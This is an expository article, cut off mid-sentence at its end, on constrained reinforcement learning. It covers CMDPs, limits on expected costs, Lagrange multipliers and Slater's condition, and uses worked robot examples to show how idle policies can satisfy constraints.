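# Constrained reinforcement learning with limits on expected values, and the policies that satisfy them by doing nothing

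## Constrained Markov decision processes and limits on averages

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward while keeping the expected value of some cost below a limit. The cost might be the torque in a robot's joints, the energy a vehicle draws or the chance of a collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limits, so a designer who wants to discourage a side effect has to penalize it in the reward and guess how large the penalty should be.

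An agent that does nothing tends to incur very little cost, so it can satisfy every limit without performing its task, and training sometimes produces such an agent. How easily this happens depends on what the limit restricts and on how the learning algorithm trades cost against reward. Both the limits and the algorithms are based on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a mathematical framework that Eitan Altman set out in the 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping others within bounds. Reinforcement learning researchers later applied the framework to robots and, more recently, to language models.

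### A walking robot as a decision process

Suppose a legged robot has to walk forward. At regular intervals, its computer reads the joint angles, the speed and the tilt of the body. This reading is the *state*, $s$. The computer then picks an *action*, $a$, which sets a torque for each motor. Because feet slip and motors are noisy, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The robot also receives a *reward* $R(s,a)$, such as the distance in metres that it moved forward. Together with a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, these form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

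A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state; any other policy randomises. Starting the robot and letting the policy run produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the usual score for a policy is its expected discounted return:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\bigr].$$

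The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a metre walked a hundred steps from now counts as 0.37 of a metre walked now, and the weights on all steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all trajectories possible under the policy, weighted by their probability.

### Adding a limit

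A CMDP adds a second function, the cost $C(s,a)$, and a limit $d$. For the robot, let the cost be the torque that its motors apply. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as the return, with $C$ in place of $R$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the training algorithm CPO, uses this formulation for any number of costs, each with its own limit. A policy that satisfies every limit is *feasible*. Some authors flip the sign and require a secondary reward to stay above a threshold, which is equivalent. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) treats a CMDP as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the rest restrict the policy.

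The older alternative is to train on $R - wC$, with a fixed penalty weight $w$ chosen in advance. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, object that the weight has no simple relation to the cost the trained policy incurs, so finding a good weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself. By contrast, an engineer can read a limit in newton-metres off a data sheet.

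Unlike a penalty, a limit also stops affecting how policies are ranked by cost once they meet it. If the limit is 10 newton-metres, a policy that uses 2 and a policy that uses 9.9 are equally acceptable, and only reward determines which is better. Feasibility doesn't depend on reward, so a policy that leaves the robot lying on the ground with its motors off is feasible too. The worked example in the next section covers this case.

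### Sums, averages and probabilities

The expected cost can take several forms, and three of them recur in practice. The formula above limits a **discounted sum**:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[C(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,C(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 C(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\bigr] \le d.$$

Let $C$ be the energy the robot draws from its battery in one step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady 5 joules per step gives a discounted sum of 500, so $d = 500$ allows that rate. It also allows a higher rate later if the rate at the start is lower, because later joules are discounted more.

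A **per-step average** removes that bias towards the beginning:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

"At most 10 newton-metres of torque on average over the walk" is a constraint of this form. Training can't reach the limit $T\to\infty$, so *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) averages the cost over the batch of steps the agent has just collected.

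To limit the **probability of an event**, let the cost be 1 at the moment the event happens and 0 otherwise. If each run ends when the robot falls, the expected undiscounted total is the probability of a fall:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the robot falls at step } t\}\right] = \Pr{}_\pi(\text{fall}) \le \delta.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists falling as the standard example of a constrained cost in robotics. Discounting gives later falls less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 100 adds 0.37 to the discounted sum instead of 1, so a limit of 0.01 on the expected sum would let the robot fall at step 100 in 2.7% of its runs.

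The average cost has a slightly different meaning when an event can recur. If the cost is 1 at every step on which the robot has a foot off the path and 0 at every other step, the average cost is the share of steps with a foot off the path. Roy and colleagues recommend costs of this kind because their meaning is clear before any training starts. They point out that when costs were harder to interpret, earlier researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn which limits were sensible.

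### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

If the states and actions are finite in number and the transition probabilities are known, there is an exact method for finding the best feasible policy. It replaces the policy by a table of how often each state and action occurs. For a discounted problem the entries are

$$x_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr{}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

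This table is the policy's *occupancy measure*. Its entries are non-negative and add up to 1, so each is a share of the robot's (discounted) time: so much of it upright with a strong push, so much of it tilted with a weak one. Return and cost follow by multiplication and addition:

$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a), \qquad J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x_\pi(s,a)\,C(s,a).$$

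Both are linear in $x$ but not in the policy, because a different action in one state changes how often later states occur. A CMDP is therefore not convex as a problem over policies, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, and a search by small improvements has no general guarantee of reaching the best policy.

Not every table is possible. The robot cannot spend more time in a state than its starts and arrivals there allow, which gives one equation for each state:

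$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

A non-negative table satisfies these flow equations if and only if it belongs to some policy; *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) cites this as a known result. The CMDP thus becomes a linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Efficient solvers for such problems have existed for decades. The policy is then $\pi(a|s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, where $x$ is the solution. Nobody solves a real robot's problem this way, because its joint angles are continuous and its dynamics are unknown, but the linear programme matters here because it shows what the best policy looks like.

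An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but an MDP with a limit on an average may not. Suppose the robot chooses a gait at every stride. A trot covers 1.2 metres per stride at an average torque of 14 newton-metres, a walk covers 0.9 metres at 8, and the limit on average torque is 10. Always trotting exceeds the limit, while always walking stays 2 newton-metres below it. A policy that trots with probability one third and walks otherwise has an average torque of exactly 10 and covers 1.0 metre per stride, more than any feasible deterministic policy.

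A single constraint can make randomisation necessary, as the gaits show, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect it with problems that have several. Little randomisation is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. Under one torque limit, the robot need only randomise between two actions in one state.

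Randomised policies may be undesirable in practice. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A deterministic policy is predictable, but the best one is harder to find. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known and most computer scientists expect none. McMahan's algorithm approximates the deterministic optimum to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

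For per-step averages, the linear programme needs a further assumption. The conversion works if the process is *unichain*, meaning that under every policy the robot eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. A robot that can fall and get up again may violate this. For example, a policy could keep the robot walking if it is upright and leave it on the ground if it is down, so where it ends up depends on where it started. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) studies a wider class of processes that includes such cases. In this class, the set of achievable occupancy measures can lack some points on its boundary. For example, no fixed policy makes the robot spend exactly half its time walking and half lying down, because switching between them takes time, but a policy that switches rarely enough comes as close as desired. The paper proves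 that these missing points do not change the best achievable value.

### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

Learning algorithms for large problems mostly take another route, which turns the limit into a price. Define the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Imagine an opponent who picks $\lambda$ to make this quantity as small as possible after seeing the policy. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can drive the value to minus infinity. If the policy meets the limit, the best the opponent can do is to make the second term vanish, which leaves $J_R(\pi)$. Maximising over policies against this opponent is therefore the original problem in another form:

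$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \max_{\pi:\, J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi).$$

Now reverse the order, so that $\lambda$ comes first and the policy responds. Because expectations add up, the Lagrangian for a fixed $\lambda$ is just the expected return under the reward $R(s,a) - \lambda C(s,a)$, plus the constant $\lambda d$. That is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any standard algorithm can work on it. Write $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ for the best value. A feasible policy never loses from the second term, so $g(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the true optimum whatever $\lambda$ is. The task is to find the $\lambda$ that brings this upper bound down as far as it will go. The function $g$ is convex, and its slope at $\lambda$ is $d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy that responds best to $\lambda$. Moving downhill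 gives the update that most constrained algorithms use in some form:

1. With the current $\lambda$, run the policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy on the combined reward $R - \lambda C$.
3. Estimate the expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ of the result.
4. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$, with a small step size $\eta$, and start again.

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays under it. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the constraint does not affect the policy's training until the policy exceeds the limit again.

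In the two-gait example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.01$. The robot trots, which exceeds the limit by 4 newton-metres, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.04. Trotting still scores better, so $\lambda$ rises again to 0.08, where walking scores better. Walking is 2 newton-metres under the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.06 and then to 0.04, where the robot trots again. The cycle then repeats for ever, with one round of trotting followed by two of walking. Averaged over the cycle, this is the optimal mixture, but the robot never has the optimal policy at any one moment. The two gaits tie at $\lambda^* = 0.05$, where each newton-metre lowers the score as much as losing five centimetres of progress per stride.

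Practitioners know this swinging well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price and warns that the policy breaks the limit if the multiplier adjusts too slowly and becomes overly conservative if it adjusts too aggressively. If the penalty is heavy enough, the best response is to do nothing. One remedy in the textbook comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who in 2020 borrowed the PID controller from engineering. The plain update only accumulates past violations, while their version also responds to the size of the current violation and to its trend.

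The problem persists, and according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), part of the cause is that the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$. For a policy with a fixed cost $c$, it depends on $\lambda$ through the term $\lambda(d-c)$. A straight line is lowest at one end of its range, so an exact minimiser jumps between no penalty and the heaviest penalty available, even with perfect measurements of the cost. The paper adds a quadratic term, which turns the line into a curve and makes the multiplier change smoothly with the cost.

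### Strong duality and the Slater condition

The method of prices would be of little use if the lowest upper bound lay well above the true optimum. *Strong duality* is the property that the two coincide:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\, \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) \;=\; \max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\, \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda).$$

For the gaits, $g(0.05) = 1.2 - 0.05 \times (14-10) = 1.0$, the same 1.0 metre per stride that the randomised policy achieves.

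The usual sufficient condition for a zero duality gap is *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy $\bar\pi$ to have an expected cost strictly below the limit, $J_C(\bar\pi) < d$. For finite problems, *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) credits the result to Altman. Paternain and colleagues proved it for continuous states and actions, which is the robot's situation, assuming bounded rewards. Their argument uses occupancy measures. If two policies are optimal for two different limits, a weighted average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose return and cost are the same weighted averages. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit, so a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$ can touch its graph from above at $d$. Together with Slater's condition, this makes the duality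 gap zero.

In a finite discounted CMDP strong duality needs less than this, because it holds for every feasible linear programme. Yu and colleagues likewise require only feasibility for their long-run averages. What Slater's condition adds in these cases is a ceiling on the multiplier. The policy $\bar\pi$ is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines $g(\lambda^*)$, and $g(\lambda^*)$ equals the optimal return $J^*$, so

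$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{J^* - J_R(\bar\pi)}{d - J_C(\bar\pi)}.$$

For a torque limit, the obvious choice of $\bar\pi$ is to leave the robot's motors off. The robot then covers no distance and uses none of the 10 newton-metres allowed, so the bound gives $\lambda^* \le 1.0/10 = 0.1$, while the true value is 0.05. This do-nothing policy can spoil training, but in the theory it guarantees that a moderate multiplier is enough.

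Strong duality compares the best possible values but does not guarantee that training finds them. Paternain and colleagues show that if a neural network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$, the loss from being limited to the policies it can represent is of order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They add that the networks in common use, which output the mean and sometimes the spread of a single distribution, generally cannot match policies this closely. Such a network has no good way to represent a policy that chooses either a trot or a walk but never a gait in between. The paper's convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best response to each multiplier. An agent stuck at a poor policy, such as one that has collapsed into inaction, violates that assumption.

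The researchers tested the theory on a grid with two bridges between start and goal. The shorter route crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm computed the exact best response to each multiplier, the gap fell to practically zero. When a single step of ordinary policy learning replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. When the researchers merged the grid cells into very coarse blocks, so that the agent had to act the same way across large areas, it could not learn a successful policy.

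Strong duality also depends on fixed dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must handle the worst case. The duality gap in this problem is nonzero, but it closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

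### What a limit on an average leaves open

An expectation constraint limits the average cost over many runs. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) call it "soft" in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* because single trajectories may exceed the limit as long as the average does not. For example, a robot that uses 5 newton-metres in nine runs out of ten and 55 in the tenth averages 10, so it satisfies a limit of 10. When costs cannot be negative, the constraint guarantees only that a single run's cost reaches $k$ times the limit with probability at most $1/k$.

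A limit on the average is too weak for some costs. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that a single excessive torque can permanently damage a robot's hardware, and for such cases they list per-state constraints, $C(s_t,a_t) \le d$ at every step. Limits on the total cost of a run fall between these two. McMahan distinguishes *almost-sure* constraints, under which the total stays within budget in every possible run, from *anytime* constraints, under which the running total never exceeds the budget. The two differ when costs can be negative, as when a vehicle refuels. Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs.

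An expectation constraint can become a hard constraint. Subramanian and colleagues note that if costs are never negative and the limit is zero, no run may incur any cost. If the cost were torque, only policies that never switch the motors on would satisfy the constraint.

Averaging also permits trades between situations. Suppose the robot is on wet ground in half its runs and on dry ground in the other half. It can use 15 newton-metres on wet ground because it uses 5 on dry ground, and it will seem to ignore its limit to someone who watches only the wet runs. Planning theory normally relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, and that limits on individual sample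 paths avoid the problem. Averaging also permits trades over time within a single run. Under a per-step average, a robot that has lain still for ten minutes can exceed 10 newton-metres for the next ten minutes and stay within its limit.

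## How a policy that does nothing can satisfy a constraint: a worked example

Suppose that a robot has three choices at every step. It can rest, which takes no torque and earns no reward. It can walk, at a torque of 0.4 and a reward of 1, or run, at a torque of 0.8 and a reward of 3. Torque here means a share of the motors' maximum, and its average over time may not exceed 0.4. The choice at one step has no effect on the next, so the problem has a single state and a policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1:

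$$\max \; p_{\text{walk}} + 3\,p_{\text{run}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.4\,p_{\text{walk}} + 0.8\,p_{\text{run}} \le 0.4.$$

A robot that always rests has an average torque of 0, so it satisfies the limit but earns nothing. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) note in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that zero-torque policies in general satisfy such a limit. A robot that always walks has an average torque of 0.4, the most the limit allows, and earns 1 per step. Running earns 3.75 per unit of torque, while walking earns 2.5. The limit allows the robot to run in half of all steps if it rests in the others, which earns an average of 1.5 per step. No feasible policy does better, since no action earns more than 3.75 times its torque and $3.75 \times 0.4 = 1.5$.

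Resting is therefore both the trivial feasible policy and half of the best one.

### The penalty at which resting and running tie

Suppose we replace the limit with a fixed penalty, subtracting $w$ from the reward for each unit of torque. Walking then scores $1 - 0.4w$, running scores $3 - 0.8w$, and resting scores 0 for any $w$.

| Penalty weight | Rest | Walk | Run | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
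| 3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | run |
| 3.75 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | rest or run |
| 4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | rest |

The best policy is to run permanently, at twice the torque limit, when the weight is below 3.75, and to rest permanently when it is above. Walking is never the best policy, because it beats resting only at weights under 2.5 and beats running only at weights over 5. At exactly 3.75, permanent rest, permanent running and every mixture of the two score the same, so maximising the score does not select the right mixture, which is half and half.

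Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove the same all-or-nothing result for the one-variable problem of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. With a penalty coefficient under 1, the solution ignores the limit. With a coefficient over 1, it pushes $\sin x$ all the way to zero, which makes the objective much worse. They explain that, in general, a fixed weighting can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. For the robot, the envelope is the straight line from resting to running. At a torque of 0.4, the reward on this line is 1.5, so walking, with a reward of 1, lies below it. If running earned only 1.5, walking would lie above the line, and any weight between 1.25 and 2.5 would produce a robot that always walks. Always walking would then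 be the best feasible policy.

More tuning doesn't help when no suitable weight exists. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero, and a search finds the right coefficient after seven full training runs. For the robot, the search would never end, and the coefficient would approach 3.75 while the policy jumped between running and resting. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for soft preferences and object to them only where a requirement is not negotiable.

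The number 3.75 is also the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The upper bound from the previous section is here

$$g(\lambda) = \max(0,\; 3 - 0.8\lambda) + 0.4\lambda,$$

which falls until $\lambda = 3.75$, where it equals 1.5, and rises afterwards. As a price, the multiplier gives the value of a looser limit: with 0.5 in place of 0.4, the robot could earn 1.875, a gain of 3.75 times 0.1.

As with the two gaits, an adaptive multiplier oscillates around this value, and only the average over the oscillations is optimal. Here the policy switches between always running and always resting, so an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment ends up with a robot that never moves.

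*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* has a similar example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a central one. No fixed weights single out the optimal policy, and at the correct weights every policy scores the same. The paper proposes giving the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier after training. With this method, the walking robot would run until its excess torque had built up, rest until the excess was offset, and then run again.

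### Resting as the source of slack

Slater's condition asks for a policy with a cost strictly below the limit. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, call the condition mild because designers usually know such a policy in advance, and according to *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) it "holds trivially" in many practical problems. For the robot, permanent rest is such a policy, with a slack of 0.4. The standard bound on the multiplier gives

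$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{1.5 - 0}{0.4 - 0} = 3.75,$$

which is exactly the true value. For the two gaits in the previous section, the same bound was twice the true value.

The bound is exact only if the policy that supplies the slack is a best response to $\lambda^*$. Resting is a best response here because, at a multiplier of 3.75, its slack of 0.4 contributes 1.5, which equals the optimal reward. In the example with two gaits, leaving the motors off scored 0.5 at the optimal multiplier and the gaits scored 1.0, so the bound was loose. An exact bound is therefore a warning that, at the optimal multiplier, the training objective gives the idle policy the same score as the best one.

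Other policies give weaker bounds or none. A policy of walking half the time and resting the other half earns 0.5 with a slack of 0.2, which gives a bound of 5. A policy of always walking has no slack, so it gives no bound.

Algorithms use the bound to keep the multiplier from growing indefinitely. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* confines it to a range that extends somewhat beyond the bound. The designer doesn't need to know the optimal reward of 1.5 beforehand, because no step earns more than 3 and the multiplier is therefore at most $3/0.4 = 7.5$. A ceiling of 7.5 still allows multipliers well above 3.75, where resting is the better choice.

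### Two variants of the problem

A designer could instead ask for the least torque that achieves an average reward of at least 1. Permanent rest violates this success constraint. Running uses 0.267 units of torque per unit of reward and walking uses 0.4, so the best policy runs a third of the time and still rests for the other two thirds, with an average torque of 0.267.

The multiplier now multiplies the reward and equals 0.267, or 1/3.75. Slater's condition requires a policy that earns more than 1. Permanent running is such a policy, but resting is not. If the multiplier starts at zero, the robot first learns to rest, because training initially only minimises torque. It begins to move once the shortfall in reward raises the multiplier enough.

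McMahan proves, for deterministic policies, that minimising cost while requiring the highest reward achievable within the budget solves the original problem. The same holds for the robot's randomised policies. With a required reward of 1.5, the least-torque policy again runs half the time. To use this equivalence, a designer has to know the figure of 1.5 first.

The other variant caps torque at 0.4 in every step, which is a per-state constraint. The robot can no longer run, and using less torque in one step doesn't let it use more in the next. The best policy is to walk all the time. It earns a third less reward than the optimum under the average limit, but it is deterministic and never idle.

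| Problem | Best policy | Average torque | Average reward | Permanent rest feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reward, average torque at most 0.4 | run 1/2, rest 1/2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | yes |
| Least torque, average reward at least 1 | run 1/3, rest 2/3 | 0.267 | 1 | no |
| Most reward, torque at most 0.4 in every step | always walk | 0.4 | 1 | yes |

### Four causes of inactive behaviour

An agent may be inactive because its objective does not reward the task, because only inactivity satisfies the limit, because training fails to find better feasible policies, or because the best policy includes some inactivity. Small changes to the example reproduce each of these four cases.

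If the designer minimizes torque without requiring any reward, the best policy is never to move, and a better algorithm will only find it sooner. A misplaced bonus can have the same effect. Tessler and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that receives reward for forward speed and a bonus for staying alive. If running often causes a fall, and a fall ends the episode, a robot that stands still collects the bonus for longer and may earn more in total. If falls didn't end the episode, a bonus that is the same for every action would not change their ranking. The remedy in such cases is to change the reward or add a success constraint.

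How tight a limit must be to force inaction depends on whether it applies to the average or to every step. Under an average limit $d$ of up to 0.8, the robot can run for a share $d/0.8$ of the time and earn a reward of $3.75d$. The reward falls in proportion to the limit, and only a limit of zero forces permanent rest. At zero, the multiplier can also never decrease, because no policy can be under the limit. If the limit instead applies to every step, the robot walks when it is 0.4 but can only rest when it is 0.39.

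Real and simulated bodies need a minimum force to move, so limiting their motors can cause a similarly abrupt drop in performance. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes experiments from 2019 in which a researcher scaled the torque limits of simulated characters by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Lower limits made training more likely to get stuck, and below some threshold the characters failed to walk.

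That failure alone does not prove that walking was impossible. In *Learning to Get Up* (2022), a simulated humanoid had to rise from the floor. With its torque limits fixed at 60%, 50% or 40% of the default, training was likely to fail. The humanoid did learn to get up when training started at the default limits and lowered them gradually, and its final limits averaged less than 60% of the default. At least some of the tight limits therefore allowed a solution that training with fixed limits had missed.

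Extending the three-action robot to any torque between 0 and 0.8 shows how training can miss a better policy. Rewards lie on straight lines between the three known points, and the penalty weight is fixed at 3. Running scores 0.6 and resting scores 0. But from rest, extra torque adds 2.5 per unit to the reward and 3 to the penalty, so an algorithm that makes small changes stays at rest. Above the walking torque, extra torque adds 5 per unit to the reward, so the same algorithm keeps increasing torque until the robot runs. If the weight starts at 0.9 and rises slowly to 3, the robot leaves rest early and is already running when the weight reaches 3. It still exceeds the torque limit, because raising the penalty gradually helps the robot leave rest but doesn't enforce any particular limit.

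Robotics researchers had the same problem with fixed penalties and solved it the same way. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), the four-legged robot ANYmal moved unnaturally when the penalty on joint torque and velocity was low, but when the penalty was high it stood still, which the paper calls "a good local minimum". The researchers multiplied the penalties by a factor that rose from 0.3 towards 1, and kept the terms for the task at full weight. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that another four-legged robot also tended to stand still. In that work, the factor rose from zero. A robot may also stand still only temporarily during training. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), a robot learned to stand with minimal energy use at around epoch 500,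 then began to walk using slightly more energy.

Penalties for accidents can have a similar effect. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid-shaped island, with a penalty for entering water and a reward only at the goal. After early accidents, the agent underestimated the value of every square, including the dry ones. It eventually just moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A second agent, which was also given its distance to the nearest water, learned which squares were risky and reached the goal. The researchers then had agents learn such a safety signal from their own experience.

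Unlike a fixed penalty, an adaptive multiplier can lead a resting robot to start moving. The resting robot is 0.4 under its limit, so the multiplier keeps falling, and once it drops below 2.5, small movements again bring more reward than penalty. This works only if small movements bring some reward. Where reward comes only at a distant goal, an agent can remain idle even with a multiplier of zero.

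Idleness can also be part of the optimal policy, as it is for the robot that rests half the time so that its average stays within the limit. In this case training has worked, and the limit itself permits the behaviour. The slack helps to distinguish this robot from one that has collapsed into permanent rest, because the optimal policy uses the full 0.4 allowed and the collapsed one uses none.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) found the same offsetting in language models trained under a limit on average harm, and called it "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the limit even though the second answer is unsafe. Overly restrictive answers can offset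 unsafe ones in the same way. They propose replacing every negative score with zero before averaging, so that safe answers can't offset unsafe ones.

The equivalent for the robot is to count only torque above 0.4. Resting and walking then have an excess of 0 and running has an excess of 0.4, so limiting the average excess to zero makes the robot walk all the time, as the cap on every step does. Peng and colleagues tried their version on a model whose average was already within the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit made it no safer, but training on the corrected scores reduced the number of unsafe answers.

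### When doing nothing breaks a limit

The robot in the example can rest indefinitely without adding to any constrained quantity. In general, doing nothing is feasible only if its consequences also stay within every limit. A humanoid that applies no torque falls over, which is feasible if the only constraint is on average torque. But if the probability of a fall must also stay below 1%, doing nothing violates that constraint, because the humanoid falls in almost every run that starts upright.

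The meaning of "doing nothing" also depends on how the policy controls the robot. ANYmal's policy outputs target positions for the joints, and a built-in controller converts them to torques. According to *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, such a policy can stand from the start of training, whereas one that outputs torques directly falls often at first. But standing requires some torque, so a tight enough torque limit would rule out even standing.

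A drone cannot safely switch off in the air. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), researchers started a four-rotor drone with all its policy weights at zero. It fell freely until a separate safety controller took over near the ground and commanded full thrust. After a minute of learning, the drone was roughly following its intended path.

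Partial inaction can be just as dangerous. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) tested a filter that altered a trained policy's thrust commands to keep a quadrotor out of no-fly zones. The quadrotor never entered a zone, but it crashed in 56% of episodes. In a test with an energy budget, a filter that scaled down the thrust made the quadrotor sink. In the no-fly test, choosing among whole action sequences that had passed a safety check raised the success rate from 44% to 68–100%, depending on the version of the method.

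A drone hovers instead of resting, and hovering uses power. Suppose hovering takes 0.3 of maximum power and gives no reward, fast flight takes 0.8 and gives a reward of 3, and average power use may not exceed 0.4. Hovering then leaves a slack of only 0.1, so the drone can fly fast at most a fifth of the time, and the optimal multiplier rises from 3.75 to 6. If hovering took 0.5, no policy could both keep the drone in the air and satisfy the limit.

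## Average torque limits on simulated robots

In 2018, Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots under the same kind of limit as the three-action robot. To prolong the life of the motors, they capped average torque at 25% of the maximum. Their algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training. They proved that, under certain assumptions, RCPO ends at a feasible policy. For torque, they justified the main assumption by pointing to the policy that applies no torque.

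### Why a critic cannot learn an average

Many algorithms for robot control have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second neural network that estimates the discounted reward still to come from each state, so the actor can judge an action after a few steps instead of waiting for the end of the run. The critic learns from the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

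which makes the value of a state equal to the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. A discounted cost obeys the same equation, with $C$ in place of $R$.

A per-step average does not. Let $A_n(s)$ be the average torque over the next $n$ steps from state $s$. Then

$$A_n(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\,C(s,a) + \frac{n-1}{n}\,A_{n-1}(s')\right],$$

and the weights change with $n$. Suppose that a robot uses 50% torque now and will use 20% afterwards. With two steps left, its average is 35%, and with a hundred steps left it is 20.3%. The joint angles and speeds are the same in both cases, so a critic that receives only these readings cannot get both answers right. Because CPO and similar methods handle only discounted sums, Tessler and colleagues considered them unsuitable for comparison on the torque tasks.

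Later researchers have worked with averages directly. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ACPO, an algorithm for maximising long-run average reward under a constraint, and compares it with methods that use a discount factor of 0.999. RCPO keeps the ordinary critic but changes the quantity it estimates.

### A discounted penalty and a multiplier set by the true average

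RCPO trains its actor and critic on the penalised reward $R - \lambda C$, discounted in the usual way. The critic therefore estimates

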